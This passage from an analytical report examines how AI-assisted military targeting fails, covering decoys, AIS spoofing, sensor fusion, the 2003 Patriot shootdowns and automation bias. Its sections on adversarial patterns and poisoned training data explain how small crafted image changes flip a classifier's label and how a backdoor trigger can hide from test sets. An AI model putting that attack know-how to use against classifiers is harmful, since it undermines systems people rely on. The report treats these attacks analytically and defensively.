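The Khat Shekan was easy to expose because it had no history. gCaptain notes that tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil have sometimes taken the identities of demolished ships, which do have a number and past voyages. According to Grey Dynamics' *Russian Jamming and Spoofing Threatens the Baltics*, the Finnish Coast Guard reported in October 2025 that tankers in the Baltic were faking their locations to hide visits to Russia. This creates the opposite error, because a ship of interest passes as an innocent ship somewhere else.

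Missing broadcasts also mislead. In late September, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant shipping, reported that independent tracking data showed single-digit numbers of ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz, while US naval data showed about 30 crossings a day (JMIC, 2026). JMIC had warned in March that counts based on AIS can leave out ships that switch it off or suffer interference. An analyst who treated a sea lane without AIS signals as empty would have missed most of its traffic.

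### Decoys in Ukraine and Iran

A decoy only has to look real at the level of detail the enemy's sensors can show. In Ukraine, jamming and air defences push both sides towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, so dummies that would fail a close inspection can pass from a distance. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two US Army air defence officers working in support of Ukraine, describes how this affects the hunt for Patriot air defence systems. Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five by May 2025, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots to defend itself.

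If the claims reached ten, at least three were false. The officers attribute this to decoys, though Russia may also have exaggerated or counted a damaged battery twice.

Decoys made up 38% of the drones in Russia's attacks on Ukraine in December 2025, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. This is one of the few published figures for the share of decoys in a real campaign. A defender who detected every drone without error and treated each one as armed would have misidentified 38% of them.

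Decoys in Iran have mostly come to light through doubts about strike damage. The Pentagon said it had struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks, but US intelligence assessments indicate that many of the sites probably held dummy installations, according to a New York Times report summarised in i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence*, which draws on the same report, adds that decoys and hidden equipment prevent analysts from working out Iran's exact losses. Neither account gives the number of decoys, so precision can't be calculated from them.

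A decoy can thus cause errors at two points in the pipeline, first in the find and fix steps and again in the assess step. In the example with 198 decoys, an army that struck all 303 vehicles labelled as launchers and counted each one as a kill would report 303 launchers destroyed in an area that had only 100. Comparing claimed kills with the enemy's known stock would expose that error, as it did with the Patriots. But an army that doesn't know how many launchers the enemy has might conclude that few remain and stop searching.

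The United States and Israel use decoys too. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, September 2026) describes wreckage showing that US forces had flown decoys against Iran's air defences. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* reports that the two countries placed inflatable aircraft at their bases before the first massive strike, to mislead Iranians studying satellite images.

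Some of the best-known stories about decoys are unproven or false. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* covers a March 2026 dispute among social media users over whether an Israeli strike video showed a real Iranian helicopter or one painted on the ground. No official source has confirmed that it was a decoy. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* and Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* both found that a widely shared picture of painted fighter jets supposedly bombed by the United States was made with AI.

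### Patterns that mislead classifiers

A misleading pattern exploits how the network turns an image into scores, without interfering with the sensor. Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss. To attack the network, researchers keep those weights fixed and calculate which small changes to the image would raise the loss.

Such changes work much better than random noise of the same size because they all push in the same direction. In the softmax example, the raw number for "missile launcher" was 2.8 and the one for "fuel truck" was 0.9, a lead of 1.9. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, and a change too small to notice in each pixel moves the lead by 0.0003. If an adversary chooses the direction of every change, the lead moves by 10,000 × 0.0003, or 3. The label then switches to "fuel truck" with a score of about 0.70, assuming that the two raw numbers shift by equal amounts in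 opposite directions. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by only about 0.0003 × √10,000, or 0.03, so a test with random noise would not reveal this weakness.

Most experiments are digital: researchers alter the image file after the sensor has recorded it. In 2020 an Air Force official told FlightGlobal that scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an image that anyone would recognise as an airliner but that leading software labelled a pig. Majumder describes digital experiments on radar classifiers from about the same time, in which researchers altered finished images from MSTAR, the benchmark of military vehicles. With a second data set, they altered the raw radar data before forming the images. This is closer to a real attack, but an attacker would find it hard to get the same control over an aircraft's radar.

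Defences have improved in digital tests. *Adversarial training* adds misleading images with their correct labels to the training set. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* that this method is slow, and that much of its benefit can disappear when engineers compress a network to fit a small onboard computer. Their project tested a filter that adds noise to an image and then uses a second network to reconstruct a clean version. A smaller, faster version of the filter raised accuracy on manipulated images from 55.7% to 74.3%, even when the attack took the defence into account, but about a quarter of the images were still mislabelled.

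Another method from the project estimates the network's uncertainty so that software can set doubtful images aside. It accepted about 87% of ordinary images and at most 5% of manipulated ones. The images came from existing datasets of subjects such as house numbers and weeds, so the rates may not hold for military vehicles or new kinds of attack.

A physical attack has to change the object itself, and its success rate is often lower because the pattern must still work after distance, lighting, viewing angle and the camera have altered it. A launcher that fills only 47 pixels at 16 km leaves little room for a fine pattern. Physical attacks can still work at short range. FlightGlobal cites an experiment in which a few stickers made a driverless car's software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Savva and colleagues say the vulnerability of infrared, radar and similar sensors to both digital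 and physical attacks is underexplored.

The most effective digital attacks use the network's weights, which a military would keep secret. Without them, an adversary has to try inputs and observe the results, or develop a pattern on a similar network and hope that it also works on the military's.

Human review is more useful against patterns than against decoys. Bruce Draper, who led a Pentagon research programme on such deception, told FlightGlobal that "what spoofs them is different from what spoofs us." An analyst who sees a clear image of a launcher with odd markings may recognise it at once, but a good dummy launcher can fool both the analyst and the classifier.

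### Poisoned training data

Poisoning corrupts the data used to train the system. An adversary who can add or relabel training images could deliberately cause the clustered error described earlier, in which every crane lorry of one model was labelled as a launcher and the test set did not reveal the error because it had the same fault.

Poisoning is harder to find when it creates a *backdoor*, a learned response to one otherwise unimportant visual feature. If that feature always appears with the wrong label in the poisoned images, the network may learn to respond to it and behave normally in every other case. If none of 10,000 test images contains the feature, the network's measured accuracy and calibration can both be excellent, but those results don't show how it will classify the vehicles on which the adversary uses the feature.

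Wright expects attacks on ship sensors to come mostly through insiders who introduce malicious code with software updates. Training data can also reach a classifier through trusted people and suppliers. Records of who supplied and labelled each image can help trace a fault. Independent checks of a sample of labels can find common errors, but a small sample may easily miss a few dozen poisoned images among thousands.

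Decoys might also poison training data without anyone breaking into a system. If analysts using Maven confirm a dummy as a launcher and its images go into the next training set, the network will also learn the dummy's appearance as that of a launcher. This mechanism is hypothetical, and there appears to be no public case of poisoned data in a military targeting system.

### Cross-checks between sensors

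Deceiving two different sensors is harder than deceiving only a camera. If a thermal camera exposes nine in ten of the 198 decoys and still accepts all 95 launchers, s falls from 0.02 to 0.002 and precision rises from 31% to 76%. The benefit disappears if the decoys also give off convincing heat.

Savva and colleagues tested software that combined ordinary and infrared drone images of vehicles. Its mean average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, was 53% on unaltered images, compared with 40% for the ordinary camera alone. Adding random noise, which was not designed to deceive the software, reduced the scores to 21% and 16%. When detections from the two cameras overlap by more than half, the software uses the infrared label, so an adversary who knew this rule would only have to fool the infrared camera.

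Cross-checks on position have a similar weakness. The same project corrects satellite navigation by comparing camera views with satellite maps. In tests with a road vehicle, the method reduced an initial error of 8 metres by more than 66%, 10 metres by 50%, and 15 metres by only about 20%. Because the system uses the reported position to decide which piece of map to fetch, a spoofed position several kilometres away could make it compare the camera's view with the wrong place.

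Sensors that seem independent may share a source of error. The Radionavigation Laboratory notes that GPS sets clocks on ships and helps regulate their radar equipment. Traficom warns that a ship's radar display can start to rotate if it takes its heading from a satellite compass that has lost its signal. The Swedish Maritime Administration's *NAVTEX warnings in force* listed interference with radar, AIS and satellite navigation together across most of the Baltic. An operator who sees radar and GPS agree may therefore be seeing the same error in both.

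Software can look for signs of an attack in the sensor data. Wright proposes training it on examples of normal operation, bad weather and known attacks, and comparing sensors that measure different things. This should work best for attacks that resemble past ones, and Wright acknowledges that countermeasures have to change whenever adversaries change their methods. Wright gives the example of the Stuxnet computer virus, which made the sensor signals from centrifuges look normal while the machines spun until they broke.

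Surprising results are also poor evidence of manipulation. Keri Pearlson of MIT told FlightGlobal that militaries use AI partly to find things analysts would not expect. They therefore cannot assume that an unexpected output is wrong. A system that rejected every detection on which its sensors disagreed would miss more real targets, and an adversary could exploit that by disturbing one sensor.

All of these checks depend on having enough time. Trackers needed several hours to expose the Khat Shekan, which was fast enough for a slow tanker, but a mobile launcher may leave before a satellite can take another picture.

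### Whether spoofing has caused a documented AI targeting error

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a strike on a wrong target to the spoofing of an AI system, though militaries have hit decoys. *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (Trench Art, 2026) reports that a Russian drone struck a fake Ukrainian F-16 at an air base in January 2026. But there is no public evidence that a classifier, rather than a person watching the drone's video, mistook the decoy for a real aircraft.

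The campaign against Iran comes closest to a documented case of decoys misleading an AI targeting system. US forces used Maven there, and US intelligence suspects that many of the sites they struck held dummies, so Maven may well have processed data on some of the decoys. To trace an error to Maven, investigators would need the original sensor data, the label the software gave each site, and proof of what was really there. The Pentagon has published none of these.

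The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. A military that believes it has destroyed a real launcher has little reason to investigate. If it does discover the mistake, it has good reason not to disclose it, because the enemy would learn which decoys work.

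## How errors combine across stages and across sensors

After a targeting system mislabels a vehicle, each later step in the pipeline is a chance to catch the mistake before an attack. How many mistakes go uncaught depends mainly on whether those steps use independent information or rely on an earlier step's output.

### The chance of completing the chain

Adams, Kyer and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains*, modelled the six steps from find to assess as a series of events that each succeed or fail. If a step fails, the chain ends. Each step's probability of success, written p, therefore applies only if every earlier step has succeeded, and the chance of completing the chain is

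**P(all six steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆**

A chain of reliable steps can still be fairly unreliable. If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 74% of the time (0.95⁶). In the team's own example, the first three steps each succeed 90% of the time and the last three 80%, so the chain succeeds 37.3% of the time. Raising one of the last three steps to 90% would increase that to about 42%.

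Nobody knows the step probabilities exactly, so Adams and colleagues also built Bayesian versions in which the probabilities vary. In one, each step's probability comes from a beta distribution (which covers the numbers from 0 to 1) with an average of 10/11. The chance of completing all six steps is then (10/11)⁶, or 56.4%. Fixing every step at 10/11 gives the same result, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

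A more flexible version also treats some settings of the distributions as random. It has no simple formula, so the team ran 10,000 simulations, and 24.7% of the chains succeeded. That rate is low largely because the track step's settings imply an average success rate slightly below one half. All of these inputs are illustrative, so the results don't describe any real force.

If one unknown factor, such as the weather, instead gives all six steps the same probability of success on a given day, the chance of completing the chain rises from 56.4% to 62.5% under the same beta distribution, because every step tends to go well on a good day. A shared cause can also make it more likely that the same mistake gets through every step. Adams and colleagues leave weather to later versions of the model.

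### A chain that works perfectly against the wrong object

The chain continues after a misidentification. Suppose the software labels a crane lorry a launcher. Sensors may then locate the lorry exactly and track it continuously, staff may choose a suitable weapon, the weapon may hit, and analysts may correctly report that the lorry is destroyed. If each step counts as a success whenever it does its own job, the model records a completed chain. Improving the later steps would only make the wrong strike more likely. Adams and colleagues call limiting each step to success or failure a strong assumption, and they plan to allow other outcomes.

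Wrong strikes need a separate calculation, which starts from an object that is not a target and asks how likely it is to get through every check. For three checks, A, B and C,

**P(passes all three) = P(passes A) × P(passes B, given A) × P(passes C, given A and B)**

If a target must pass three independent checks and each check passes 10% of false targets, 1 false target in 1,000 gets through. If all three checks rely on the same wrong record, a false target that passes one check may be certain to pass the other two, and up to 1 in 10 gets through. An outdated entry in a target database could have this effect, and press reports attribute the strike on the school in Minab to outdated intelligence.

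Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. The table applies three cases to the 9,900 vehicles in the running example that are not launchers. The checks are assumed to accept 86 of the 100 real launchers, as three independent checks would if each accepted 95%.

| How the checks are related | Other vehicles that pass all three | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 10 | 90% |
| 2% of the vehicles have a wrong record that fools all three checks | 203 | 30% |
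| All three rely on the same record for every vehicle | 990 | 8% |

In the middle row, the remaining 98% of the vehicles pass each check about 8% of the time, independently. Each check therefore still passes 10% of the vehicles that are not launchers, as in the other two rows. Testing the checks one at a time would show no difference between the three cases. To tell them apart, testers have to run all the checks on the same objects and count how often they are wrong together.

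Adding checks helps much less when they share a source of error. A fourth independent check would cut the 10 vehicles in the top row to 1. In the middle row, a fourth check that used the same records would cut the 203 vehicles only to 198, because 198 of them have records that cause every check to give the wrong result.

### What a label leaves out

One stage often passes its conclusion to the next without the uncertainty attached to it. The Patriot air defence system, for example, shows the crew its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

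Suppose a classifier labels two vehicles as launchers, and the correct probabilities are 55% for the first and 99% for the second. Another sensor then gives a reading on each vehicle that is ten times as likely from an ordinary lorry as from a launcher, a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The probability falls from 55% to 11% for the first vehicle, but only from 99% to 91% for the second. Staff who know the original probabilities can drop the first vehicle and keep the second.

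Staff who see only two identical labels cannot do this. If they know that such labels are right 77% of the time on average, they will put the probability for each vehicle at about 25% after the new reading, which is too high for one and far too low for the other. If they treat the label as a fact, they in effect set its probability to 100%, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can lower it unless that evidence would be impossible if the label were right.

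The label also leaves out what else the doubtful vehicle might be. If it had a 40% chance of being a fuel truck, the most useful next step would be to look for something that distinguishes a fuel truck from a launcher.

Passing on the confidence score solves the problem only if the next stage uses it sensibly. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues tested this in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024), using a civilian system that warns pilots of vehicles on a runway. A neural network looks for vehicles in images from a landing aircraft and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker then combines the detections over time to estimate the probability that a vehicle is present.

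The team ran three trackers on 12 landing scenarios and counted how often the tracker's probability was wrong by more than 0.4. These large errors became more common as the detector's calibration got worse. They increased most sharply with the simplest tracker, which divides each detector score by one minus the score and uses the result as a likelihood ratio. The other two trackers use the average and spread of recent scores, and one of them compares these with past data to see how typical they are of real and false detections.

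The simplest method can turn a small error in the detector's score into a large one. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.6 to a patch of runway that has only an even chance of being a vehicle. The tracker converts 0.6 into a likelihood ratio of 1.5. After ten images with that score, it has multiplied the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, raising the probability from 50% to 98%. The method also treats each image as independent evidence, although a shadow that resembles a vehicle in one image will probably resemble one in the next.

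Deglurkar and colleagues conclude that a well-designed later step can make up for a poorly calibrated detector, so testing the detector alone is not enough. That seems right when conditions resemble those in the tracker's past data. A tracker that learned which detector scores to expect from real vehicles on clear days could still be wrong in snow.

Position errors add up instead of multiplying. Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. When two errors are unrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so if one variance is much larger, it accounts for nearly all of the total. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, found this in simulations that used 955 outputs from an object detector. The detector's position error had more than 100 times the variance of the error added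 by the control system, so the total error had almost exactly the same spread as the detector's.

The detector's confidence score only weakly predicted the size of its position error. The correlation was −0.29, so a linear relationship with the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in the error. The correlation may have been weaker because most of the scores were high. Even so, a high score for an object's identity is not good evidence that its estimated position is accurate.

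### Combining reports from several sensors

*Sensor fusion* means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate. If the reports are independent, Bayes' rule needs only one multiplication for each report:

**posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃**

LR stands for likelihood ratio. Sensor readings are "independent" here if, among real launchers, knowing one sensor's reading does not help predict another's, and the same is true among the other vehicles. Readings from good sensors will still agree much of the time, because the sensors are observing the same object.

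Suppose 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, and three sensors each report that a particular vehicle is one, each with a claimed likelihood ratio of 19. If the claimed ratios are accurate and the reports are independent, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher are 19³ to 99, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. The next table shows how this probability changes if the claimed ratios are too high or the reports are not independent.

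| What the three reports really are | Probability of a launcher | False targets per 1,000 such vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, each with a ratio of 19, as claimed | 98.6% | 14 |
| Independent, each with a ratio of 10 | 91% | 90 |
| Three copies of one report with a ratio of 10 | 9% | 908 |

On balanced data, ratios of 19 and 10 correspond to scores of 0.95 and 0.91, so each sensor overstates its score by only about 0.04. But each overstates the odds by a factor of 1.9, and three such reports combined overstate them by a factor of 1.9³, or almost 7. Each additional sensor with the same fault makes the combined estimate more overconfident.

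Copies do far more damage. Once the software has used a report, a copy adds nothing, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In general, the ratio that belongs in the calculation for a later report is

**P(report, given a target and the earlier reports) / P(report, given no target and the earlier reports)**

A second sensor can add very little evidence when it agrees with the first if the same thing fools both. Suppose a camera reports a launcher for 95% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles, so a report is 19 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle. A second camera of the same type has the same overall rates, but when the first mistakes another vehicle for a launcher, the second makes the same mistake 60% of the time. If the second camera still detects 95% of the launchers that the first detected, its agreement is only about 1.6 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (0.95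 divided by 0.6).

### Double counting in a network

Networks can turn one observation into several without anyone noticing. A drone might report a launcher to two headquarters, each of which adds the launcher to its own map and sends the map to a third. The third headquarters has two reports of a launcher in the same place from different senders, and may count the drone's observation twice.

Loops are worse, because an observation can come back to the unit that made it. Suppose 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, and a unit's sensor reports a launcher with a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability that the vehicle is a launcher is then 9%. A neighbouring unit copies the report and sends it back as its own. If the original unit's software treats this as new evidence, its estimate rises to 50%, and to 91% after another round, even though nobody has looked at the vehicle again.

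The best way to let software discard repeated reports is to attach to each one a record of which sensor made the observation and when. This works only if every system in the network keeps the record intact, and it identifies only exact copies. Two sensors whose software was trained on the same data, or that receive the same false satellite-navigation signal, will have different records and may still make the same mistake.

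### Reports about a different object

Before software can combine two sensor reports, it has to determine whether they describe the same object. The NZ Herald describes an apparent case in which a networked air-detection system picked up an aircraft and wrongly created a second one, a "mirror track", elsewhere. An automated telescope turned to check the false track and detected a different aircraft, much farther away along the same line of sight, which the software treated as confirmation. Both instruments had detected something real, and the error came from linking their reports.

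Even a modest chance that a report has been linked to the wrong vehicle can remove most of its value. Suppose a sensor reports a launcher for 95% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles, and there is a 20% chance that the report is about the vehicle parked next to the one on the screen. If that neighbour is a launcher, the probability of a launcher report is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.95 when the vehicle on the screen is also a launcher, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23 when it is a lorry. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 4.

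Lorries that travel or park near real launchers are therefore at particular risk, especially if position or timing errors make wrong links more likely.

Linking reports has been a known weakness in air defence for decades. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, wrote in 1995 that American services and weapons systems used different message formats and track-matching algorithms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported this after the invasion of Iraq, when Coyle again blamed the difficulty of combining data from many sensors.

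### Cautious ways to combine reports

When nobody knows how far reports overlap, software can use a rule that stays on the safe side. One such rule raises each likelihood ratio to a power, or weight, before multiplying, and makes the weights add up to 1:

**posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁^w₁ × LR₂^w₂ × LR₃^w₃**

With three equal weights, three reports with a ratio of 10 count as a single report with a ratio of 10, and the probability is 9%. This is correct if the reports are copies, but if they are independent the probability should be 91%, and the rule would cause the system to miss many real targets. Weights that add up to more than 1 are a compromise, but choosing them requires some knowledge of how often the sensors are wrong together.

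*Covariance intersection* is a similar rule for positions. Suppose two reports put a vehicle in the same place, each with a typical error of 20 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging the reports reduces the typical error to about 14 metres. If both reports depend on the same faulty map, averaging doesn't reduce it. Covariance intersection keeps the stated error at 20 metres, which doesn't understate the error in either case.

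These rules protect against unknown overlap but not against reports with overstated accuracy. If the three copies each have a stated ratio of 19 when the true ratio is 10, the weighted rule gives 16% instead of 9%. That is still much closer to 9% than the 98.6% from simple multiplication.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is an air and missile defense system, and its software used programmed rules rather than machine learning to classify what its radar detected. Official inquiries have described both shootdowns in unusual detail.

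In the early hours of March 23, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The table is based on the summary of the RAF inquiry in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). IFF, "identification friend or foe", is a system in which a battery sends a coded radio signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically.

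| Stage | What went wrong | What the next stage received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification rules | The rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's descent fitted them | A track that behaved like a missile |
| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew had no warning | No reply |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes | No reply |
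| Display | The system showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery | A label |
| Decision | The crew had about a minute, little outside information, and training that told them to trust the system | An order to fire |

The missing replies were weaker evidence of a missile than they appeared to be. Without the codes, the battery could not have received a valid unencrypted reply from any aircraft, so silence on that channel had a likelihood ratio of 1. Silence on the encrypted channel was some evidence of a missile, because missiles never reply, but if 1 friendly aircraft in 10 also fails to reply, the likelihood ratio is only 10.

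The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, but published no failure rate. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missile engagements at 4,000 to 1, so the lack of an IFF reply could not by itself have made an enemy missile more likely than a friendly aircraft.

The crew may also have counted the missing IFF reply twice. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying a missile. A crew member who saw the missile symbol and then noticed that there was no reply could easily have taken this as confirmation, although the symbol already depended on it. The summary does not describe what the crew were thinking, so this is only a possibility.

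Some of the failures also had a common cause. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The inquiry believed the missing equipment might also explain why they had not received the unencrypted IFF codes. Multiplying the probabilities of the two failures as if they were independent would have made the accident look much less likely than it was.

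Checks on the aircraft's side failed too. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working. A British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during the mission. The crew could use the procedures for flying with a broken IFF only if they knew it was broken.

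*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that the Patriot system misidentified the aircraft because its IFF had failed, and that the battery's crew had followed their procedures. The RAF inquiry, however, listed the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors. Others included broad classification rules, the rules of engagement, and flight routes planned without regard to the Patriot batteries' positions.

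McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado case, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), argues that describing accidents as chains of events encourages this kind of narrow explanation. Such descriptions tend to treat the causes as independent, when the organisation and its procedures may have produced several of them. They also tend to focus on a broken part, although an accident can happen when every part works as designed. This is a fair criticism of simple chain models. Conditional probabilities can represent shared causes, but only if someone has identified them first.

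On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised the military's findings:

1. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre for air defence.
2. The command centre also designated the jet's path as a missile track.
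3. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, detected the jet. It too decided that the jet was a missile, and that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.
4. The operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".
5. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

The operators were right that they were all detecting the same object, but their agreement was much weaker evidence of what it was. The command centre made its designation after hearing from a battery, so it may have added no observation of its own. The batteries made separate detections, but they used the same type of radar and presumably similar classification rules, so whatever made the jet look like a missile to one could do the same to the other. With the earlier illustrative figures, the probability that the object was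 a missile would be 91% if the three reports were independent, but only 9% if they were versions of one report.

This is probably the clearest documented case of something like double counting in a fatal misidentification. The published summary does not cover why the jet looked like a missile or whether the battery near the front already knew the others' conclusions, so nobody outside the investigation can calculate how much the reports overlapped.

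In a third incident, a Patriot battery and a US aircraft each misidentified the other. Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had left their battery on automatic while they took cover, and that its radar wrongly identified an American F-16 as hostile. The Defense Science Board described a US aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery because the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

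### What the inquiries recommended

An Army briefing soon after the invasion concluded that electronic identification of aircraft had "too many points of failure". Government Executive reported that in earlier tests, a flood of IFF requests had overloaded aircraft transponders. In that situation, sending more queries could make identification worse. The briefing recommended relying more on procedures, such as agreed safe areas for friendly aircraft, which can still work when the electronics fail.

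Procedures can also fail. The same article repeated a report that the Tornado had missed its safe zone on the way back, but the RAF inquiry later found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures. The inquiry faulted the planning behind those procedures.

A 1988 exercise described by UPI (2003) had also suggested how much depended on IFF. The military simulated jamming of both IFF and radio, and Patriot crews "fired on" friendly jets half the time when they strayed into zones reserved for missiles. The rate fell once IFF was working again.

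The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that batteries could be "very much alone", because the different air defence systems lacked links and could not match one another's tracks. Slower decisions might have saved the Tornado, whose classification would probably have changed as it turned, but they could also have let a missile through. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

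Better links would not have prevented the loss of the F/A-18, because the batteries and the command centre were already exchanging reports. A network helps when it brings in different information, such as a flight plan or a reply to another radar. Passing only the same mistaken classification from one site to the next raises confidence without improving accuracy.

American forces lost another aircraft in this way in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets over the Red Sea region and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft was down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown". Investigators cited a "false belief" that the link and IFF were working properly. The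 Navy's inquiry, quoted by Task & Purpose, found that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). On December 4, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reported that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, and was still investigating.

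## How people review the output, and what happened at Minab

With software such as Maven, a person is supposed to approve each strike and has the last chance to catch a wrong label. To catch one, the reviewer needs time, evidence the software did not use, and a score that reflects how likely the label is to be right.

### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds. Working around the clock, a targeting cell of 20 people, roughly the size of the Maven cell described earlier, would have 29 minutes of staff time for each target. A cell of 2,000, roughly the size of the 2003 Iraq war cell, would have 48 hours. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because US staff had prepared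 many of the Iranian targets in advance and most of the 2,000 presumably had other jobs. Still, staff might have noticed a mistake in some of the hours that the software saves. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence on each target.

Extra time helps little if the reviewer has only the image or database entry that caused the software's error. A recent satellite picture, or a call to someone who has seen the place, can reveal mistakes that the original data would not.

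Even a reviewer with good evidence may not use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the running example, the pipeline labels 95 launchers and 99 other vehicles as launchers. Suppose a proper check accepts 95% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles, but the reviewer checks only some of the labels and approves the rest without checking them.

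| Share of labels properly checked | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Half | 93 | 52 | 64% |
| One in ten | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| None | 95 | 99 | 49% |

If only about half the labels are right, a reviewer who checks one in ten and approves the rest unchecked will approve about 95% of them. A military could therefore look for automation bias in its own records by comparing reviewers' approval rate with the pipeline's measured precision. If the approval rate is much higher, the reviewers are probably not checking the labels.

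Well-calibrated scores help a reviewer with little time choose which labels to check. Suppose 50 labels are scored 0.60 and another 50 are scored 0.95, and the reviewer has time to check only 50. If the scores are right, the lower group contains about 20 false targets and the higher group two or three, so the reviewer should check the lower group. But if labels scored 0.95 are right only 60% of the time, the higher group also contains about 20 false targets, and a reviewer who relies on the scores will check none of them.

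### How displayed scores change judgment

The US Army tested soldiers' use of such scores in virtual reality. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) analyses the results of 29 of the 36 active-duty soldiers recruited. In each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the soldier along a city street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

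A box surrounded the figure in every trial. In some trials, a simulated threat estimate appeared above the box, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. Seven filled dots meant roughly a 70% chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

The team had predicted that the estimates would make soldiers more accurate, but found little evidence that they changed the overall error rate. The estimates did seem to make soldiers less cautious about calling a distant figure an enemy. When the camouflage was unambiguous and the figure started far away, soldiers with only the box were wrong in about 18% of their "enemy" calls and 38% of their "friendly" calls. With the dots, the rates were 33% and 37%. The bar removed the difference too. For figures that started nearby, soldiers stayed cautious with every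 display, and at most about 10% of their "enemy" calls were wrong.

Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the display when the target is hard to see. If so, the soldiers relied on the estimate most at the distance where it was least accurate. The evidence is limited, because the uncertainty ranges for the 18% and the 33% overlap considerably and the experiment did not measure trust directly. The soldiers were also playing a game that awarded points, and they answered in 3.3 seconds on average. But a soldier or analyst is most likely to want a machine's estimate when the target is far away or the image is poor, and those conditions also make the estimate less accurate.

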